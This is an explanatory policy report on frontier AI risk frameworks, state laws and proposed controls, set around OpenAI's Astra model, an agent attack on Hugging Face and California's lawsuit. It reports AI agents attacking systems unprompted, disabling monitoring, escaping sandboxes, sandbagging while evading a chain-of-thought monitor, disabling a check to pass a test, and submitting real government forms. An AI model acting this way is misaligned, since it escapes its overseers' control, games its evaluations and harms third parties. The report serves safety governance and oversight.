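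OpenAI's separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice. It covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its top two cyber tiers largely repeat the High and Critical definitions.

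This framework also has three tiers for loss of control, which consider autonomy, deception and unauthorised action together. A model in the middle tier can do complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection. For example, it might insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides its actions well enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. For example, it might acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it.

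The top tier comes close to describing the combination as one risk. But OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and doesn't assign fixed safeguards to each tier. It decides case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and doesn't deploy the model if it isn't.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, has no formal threshold for cyber abilities. Its closest equivalent covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately capable of acting autonomously and deceptively. A separate threshold covers systems that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams, including AI research. Anthropic commits to publishing reports on these risks, but it no longer promises to pause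 whenever its safeguards fall short.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for cyberattacks and for AI research. The cyber level depends on how much a model helps attackers cause severe harm, so it is mainly about misuse. The framework also has exploratory levels for models whose reasoning and stealth might let them undermine human control. Before releasing a model that reaches one of the main levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.

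### What the laws add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, but the law defines the catastrophic risks they must address. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. In each case, the harm must reach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53.

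The EU code lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate systemic risks. It counts propensities and affordances, as well as capabilities, as sources of risk. Developers that sign the code define their own risk tiers and decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

An older proposal was much stricter. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a set of red lines. These included that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. The red lines would rule out the abilities themselves, whereas today's frameworks let developers build systems with such abilities if the safeguards are good enough.

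### Does any text treat the combination as a trigger?

None of these texts has a threshold that requires a system to find vulnerabilities, operate tools and modify its own infrastructure, all without approval of each step. Several have thresholds that combine two of these capabilities, or a capability with access.

| Text | Finding vulnerabilities | Acting alone | Changing itself or its infrastructure | What crossing the line requires |
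|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical levels | Part of the Critical cyber level; long-range autonomy is under study | Levels for speeding up AI research; replication is under study | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Three cyber tiers | Part of the loss-of-control tiers | Gaining resources is an example in the top loss-of-control tier | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
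| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | No formal threshold | One threshold joins autonomy, deception and access | A threshold for automated research | Published reports on the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | A level for help with cyberattacks | Exploratory levels for undermining control | Levels for accelerating and automating AI research | Review of a safety case |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence is a systemic risk | Autonomy counts as a capability, and oversight as an affordance | Modifying its own environment counts as a capability | Developers set tiers and keep the risk acceptable |
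| California's SB 53 | Covers cyberattacks, whatever flaws they use | Applies to attacks without meaningful human oversight | Covers evading the developer's control | Developers publish and follow a framework, and report incidents |

Separate thresholds let testers measure one ability at a time. They also catch many dangerous combinations, since a model with strong enough cyber skills triggers strict safeguards whatever else it can do.

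The gap matters most for systems below the top levels. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, as High for cybersecurity. The agents were able to take over the package service without Critical-level capabilities because they had shared credentials, plenty of time and help from one another.

OpenAI's rules take some account of access, since a significant change in how the company deploys a model, such as a major new feature, can require a new assessment. But the rules concentrate on deployment, and the July attack began during an evaluation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

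### How Astra became a Critical model

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The decision took several weeks:

- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet its new security requirements.
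- **18 August:** OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the reward-based training (reinforcement learning) of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- **1 September:** OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.
- **3 September:** OpenAI began releasing Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the designation, which includes benchmark results and two zero-days that Astra found and used during a test of recent browser flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

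This is strong evidence that Astra can find new flaws and exploit them. The published examples may not satisfy the whole definition, though, which refers to "many" critical systems and exploits of "all" severity levels. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail, but it based its decision on all its tests and may have withheld other examples for security reasons.

The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities uses the slightly looser wording "without a person guiding each step". If a person stepped in twice during a long attack, the model would meet the second condition but not the first.

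### Self-improvement and the duty to halt

Astra is at the top level for breaking into systems, but its other ratings are lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in the biological and chemical category and below High, which is the lowest level, in AI self-improvement. Each rating brings its own safeguards, and OpenAI does not combine them into an overall level.

Under the 2025 framework, the Critical rating should have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

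OpenAI describes a partial halt in which it paused some of Astra's training and internal use, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and resumed other work as each part met the new requirements. By the time it formally designated Astra as Critical, it also judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It first released the model to customers without the most advanced cyber abilities, which it reserved for a small group of testers.

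OpenAI's two goals for the safeguards were to prevent attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took without permission. These goals leave a lot of room for judgement. For example, in tests that tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate a Critical model needs.

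Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the duty, the company continued some development before it had finished deciding on its safeguards. If only the formal designation triggered it, OpenAI already had safeguards in place when it began. A company that can choose when to make the designation can therefore largely avoid the halt.

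Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company promised that the changes would bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Its guide *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, follows this approach, covering isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

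### "Cannot rule out" and "shown"

One successful exploit can show that a model has an ability, but failed tests can't rule it out. If a model fails to break into a browser in 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who ran it 100 times would succeed about 14 times. Better tools or longer runs might raise the rate further, which is why OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound.

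A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold may apply its safeguards too late, but acting whenever it cannot rule this out will restrict some models unnecessarily. Unnecessary restrictions will become more common as the tests become too easy to separate strong models from dangerous ones. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had.

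Safety training can also make a model look less capable than it is, because the model may refuse to answer test questions. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure presumably lies between the two, and OpenAI used the higher one as a cautious upper limit.

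OpenAI's framework calls for its main capability tests to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available scaffold. A Critical rating therefore describes the model without its safeguards, not the version customers get.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging.

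Astra did this because OpenAI instructed it to, so the experiment isn't evidence that the model deliberately underperformed on the tests behind its ratings. But it makes low scores less reassuring, including those that put Astra below High for self-improvement.

### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI also grades its own models. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may bring in outside testers when it considers this necessary and feasible.

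OpenAI's capacity to do this work has been in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Developers have a reason to choose a lower rating, because a higher one can delay a release and restrict sales. OpenAI still gave Astra the highest rating, which makes that judgement more credible than a lower rating would have been. OpenAI's assessment of the safeguards deserves more scrutiny, because that assessment allowed the release.

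Without outside results, one of OpenAI's tests would give too favourable a picture of Astra. The test checked whether models would attack bait systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, described earlier, a pre-release version of Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be accurate, since the tests differed and the released model may have behaved better.

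Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings. The UK institute also did not have enough time to finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor.

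### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a US state over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out.

California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models. The second is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

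Neither claim depends on whether a model reached High or Critical, so the state can more easily sue over incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which did not cause damage on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic.

Beyond that incident, the complaint alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Not all of the reported cases are confirmed cyberattacks. Some may involve agents that engineers stopped quickly, which would not be loss of control in the stricter sense used here.

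The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If they did, there is stronger evidence that agents can weaken safeguards than the July incident alone provided.

Bonta rejects the idea that the agents' behaviour excuses OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. This argument resembles the objection that the 2026 incidents were ordinary security failures, but Bonta uses it to argue that OpenAI should be held responsible.

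OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The state wants the court to order safer testing and development, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though a different count could produce a much larger sum. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than penalties of that size. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

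## Which stronger controls are proposed, and what do they cost?

California has sued OpenAI to make it test its models more safely. By then, developers and US agencies had already adopted or proposed many controls for doing so. Some limit one of the three capabilities, for example by keeping an agent off the internet. Others, such as rules for stopping a run, limit the damage an agent with all three can do. Most make AI development slower or more expensive, and outsiders have tested very few of them.

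### Vetted users for the strongest hacking skills

A developer can limit vulnerability discovery by reserving a model's full cyber abilities for vetted users. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Cyber and the advanced abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This makes misuse harder, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own staff were running the agents and had switched the filters off for the test.

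Restricted access also hinders defenders. Someone investigating a break-in has to ask a model about real attack commands, and those questions look much like an attacker's. In July, models with safeguards refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack, so the staff used open models instead.

Vetting solves this problem only for organisations that sign up before they need help. Relaxing the filters for anyone who claims to be a defender would be risky, because the attackers in the Taiwan operation got round a model's safeguards by making that claim. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that the industry could study.

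Open models also limit how long a restriction is useful. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that they are four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, then between January and April 2027 open models will match the version of Astra that OpenAI released in early September 2026. Once an open model's weights are released, nobody can recall them or make users keep the filters on.

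Some of the danger already exists. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration from June of a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines, powered by AI models that anyone can run locally. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread.

A delay of several months is still valuable if defenders use it to repair flaws. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's potential findings, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so restricting a model will achieve much more if somebody also pays for the repairs.

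### Fewer permissions, separate credentials and no internet

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends treating agents like privileged insiders, with short-lived credentials and strict limits on outside connections.

Each agent also needs its own credentials. OpenAI's agents shared a login to the package service, which let them leave messages for one another. A shared login also makes a single agent harder to stop, because revoking the login cuts off every agent that uses it.

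Revoking credentials matters because an agent may be connected to many services at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed this problem with more than 400 participants at a workshop in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that isolating one machine may not contain such an agent.

Since July, OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and put high-risk code behind two independent layers of network controls. It has also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

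Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these changes required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for OpenAI to upgrade their environments. The package service had an internet connection in July because agents needed to install software, so an offline system has to provide another way to do that.

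### Human approval of changes to infrastructure

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear.

Having a person approve every action is impractical in a large company. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 2.8 million hours, or more than 17,000 people working full-time for the month. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked about 21,000 of these actions. Reviewing only those, at five minutes each, would take about 11 people, but they would not see any dangerous action the monitor let through.

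A company can decide in advance which kinds of change always need a person's approval. Likely candidates are new accounts, wider permissions, changes to logging or network rules, and any copying of model weights, because these can prolong an agent's access or hide what it did.

The person approving a change also has to understand it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do most of the work. They advise against letting an AI system judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that system. They also want tools that detect agents using large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes. These recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, not from trials.

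Approval achieves little if the agent can change the system that enforces it. On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them as the first government guidance of this kind. The agencies recommend denying agents access to the monitors and logs that cover them. OpenAI has similarly adopted network controls meant to prevent an agent's workload from changing its own boundaries.

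### Rules for stopping and restarting a run

A company also needs to decide who can stop an agent and when they must do so. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If staff had received the alert at once and followed the new rule, they would have paused the runs almost three and a half hours before the agents took full control of a host machine.

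The rule will sometimes stop harmless work, because staff must act while they are still unsure. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

Restarting tests after an incident also needs rules. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests soon after the break-in to its package service, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Jake Williams of IANS called the company's failure to add monitoring at that point "nothing short of negligence". Under the agencies' practices, staff would check before restarting that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The organisation would then record its decision to restart and the remaining risk it had accepted.

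None of these controls changes the agent's tendencies. OpenAI is trying to do that by rewarding models in training when they recognise a broken or impossible task and then ask for clarification or stop safely. This addresses one cause of the July attack, the agents' persistence on impossible tasks, but it could backfire if models learned to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The agencies therefore advise developers not to correct a model in ways that make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

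### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in the months after the attack. Alongside the two-week pause in August, it stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October.

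Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her as saying that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios cautions that market pressure may determine how long companies wait, and notes that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that, six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its own pledge to pause.

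The two OpenAI pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, although they covered different work and some projects waited longer. OpenAI still released Astra in early September. A company can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, but this is little evidence of whether it would accept a delay of many months while its competitors carried on.

### What tests of the new controls found

Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents using its strongest models try to break out of the new training environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

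OpenAI repaired these weaknesses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no easy way for agents to get online without being detected by its monitors. This doesn't rule out difficult routes or ones the monitors would detect, and it depends on the monitors working. The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

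In a pilot review earlier in the year, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the researchers had not verified the fixes.

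Isolation and monitoring are the best-tested of these controls. Testers found weaknesses in both, which is a reason to use several independent layers. Large-scale human approval does not appear to have had a comparable public test.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

The pilot review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed. METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would need access to the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The three outsiders who studied the July attack had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the research model.

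In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who already work inside a company would not have to negotiate access after each incident.

On 29 September, these two companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its value will depend heavily on how independent the auditors are and what they are allowed to publish.

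The US government has little capacity to check the results itself. Its testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

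### Reporting incidents

Outsiders can't investigate an incident they don't know about. After an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox, and it later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

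Existing reporting rules apply to surprisingly few of these cases, because most of them require serious physical harm or very large losses.

| Rule | Deadline | Does it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials said no |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, as the definition is essentially the same |
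| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Disputed |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Immediately | It came after the attack |

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require an independent external investigation.

The White House demand followed a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them.

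President Trump's AI task force responded that companies have a national security obligation to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Its statement did not specify penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

A week later, NIST and its partners published voluntary practices with a definition that fits these cases better. It covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not they cause great damage. A separate category covers near misses. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

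On 12 November, the task force discussed progress on national standards for reporting. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force also considered how companies in critical sectors, such as banks and energy suppliers, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects some sharing of cyber threat information is due to expire in December.

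Developers have a similar reason to keep quiet, because a candid report may become evidence against them. California's lawsuit, for example, cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring. Legal protection for companies that report promptly would reduce this problem, but it could also shield careless companies. One compromise would protect the report but leave the company liable for the harm.

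Rules for a few large developers would also leave out many agents. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting on open models and agent tools as well. Hundreds of thousands of such tools were available by early 2026, and half of the agents people downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments.

### Three systems, three sets of controls

The burden of these controls is easier to justify if it rises with the risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve questions, such as how much autonomy an agent has and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, because an average could hide it. For example, eleven 1s and one 3 average only about 1.2.

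Three examples of AI systems are a code-review assistant, an agent that proposes patches in an isolated copy of a program, and a research agent with administrator rights on a computing cluster.

| Control | Code-review assistant | Patch agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can read the code but not change it | Can change only the copy, with no internet | Approved systems only, with its own short-lived credentials |
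| Human approval | The programmer decides what to do with each comment | A person reviews the patch before anyone installs it | A person approves changes to accounts, permissions, logs, network rules and weights |
| Monitoring | Ordinary logs | Logs and tests kept outside the copy | Monitors the agent cannot change, and staff who can stop it at any hour |
| Outside checks | None | Independent tests of the isolation if the model is highly skilled at hacking | Independent tests before the run, outside audits and incident reporting |

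The code-review assistant may find serious flaws but cannot act on them, so the company that uses it needs few controls of its own. Its developer might restrict who can use a very capable version.

The patch agent can work without approval of each step because people can delete the copy if something goes wrong. Its tests belong outside the copy because an agent may tamper with checks it can reach. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their agents got a perfect score by disabling a check in its own code. If the agent is good enough at hacking to escape the copy, it needs stronger isolation, even for the same task.

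The research agent could create accounts, turn off logs or copy weights, and some of these changes would remain after its run ended. It therefore needs every kind of control, but its operator should first ask whether it needs administrator rights. An agent that diagnoses crashing jobs has to read logs and change job settings, but it doesn't need permission to create new administrators. Removing that permission takes less work than monitoring how the agent uses it.

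Liu and colleagues' highest tier is too broad to make these distinctions by itself. A system scores a 3 for long-term memory alone, so an office assistant that remembers its users' preferences would be in the same tier as the research agent. They illustrate the scoring with an example but do not test whether it predicts harm.

### Do stronger controls favour large companies?

Some costs grow with the amount of AI a company uses. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a company that spends $10 million on running such models would pay about $2 million more.

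Other costs are about the same for every developer, so they are harder for small companies to bear. An isolated training environment takes engineers months to build, and someone has to be on call at night. The outside investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. If every developer needed a comparable investigation, OpenAI could afford it far more easily than a start-up could.

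None of the proposals includes a measurement of how much it would hurt competition. The effect should be smaller if the strictest rules apply only to systems like the research agent, since few small companies train such models or let agents administer large clusters. A small company that does so could cause as much harm as a large one, so size alone is a poor reason for an exemption.

Weak controls also cause problems, many of them for third parties. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.
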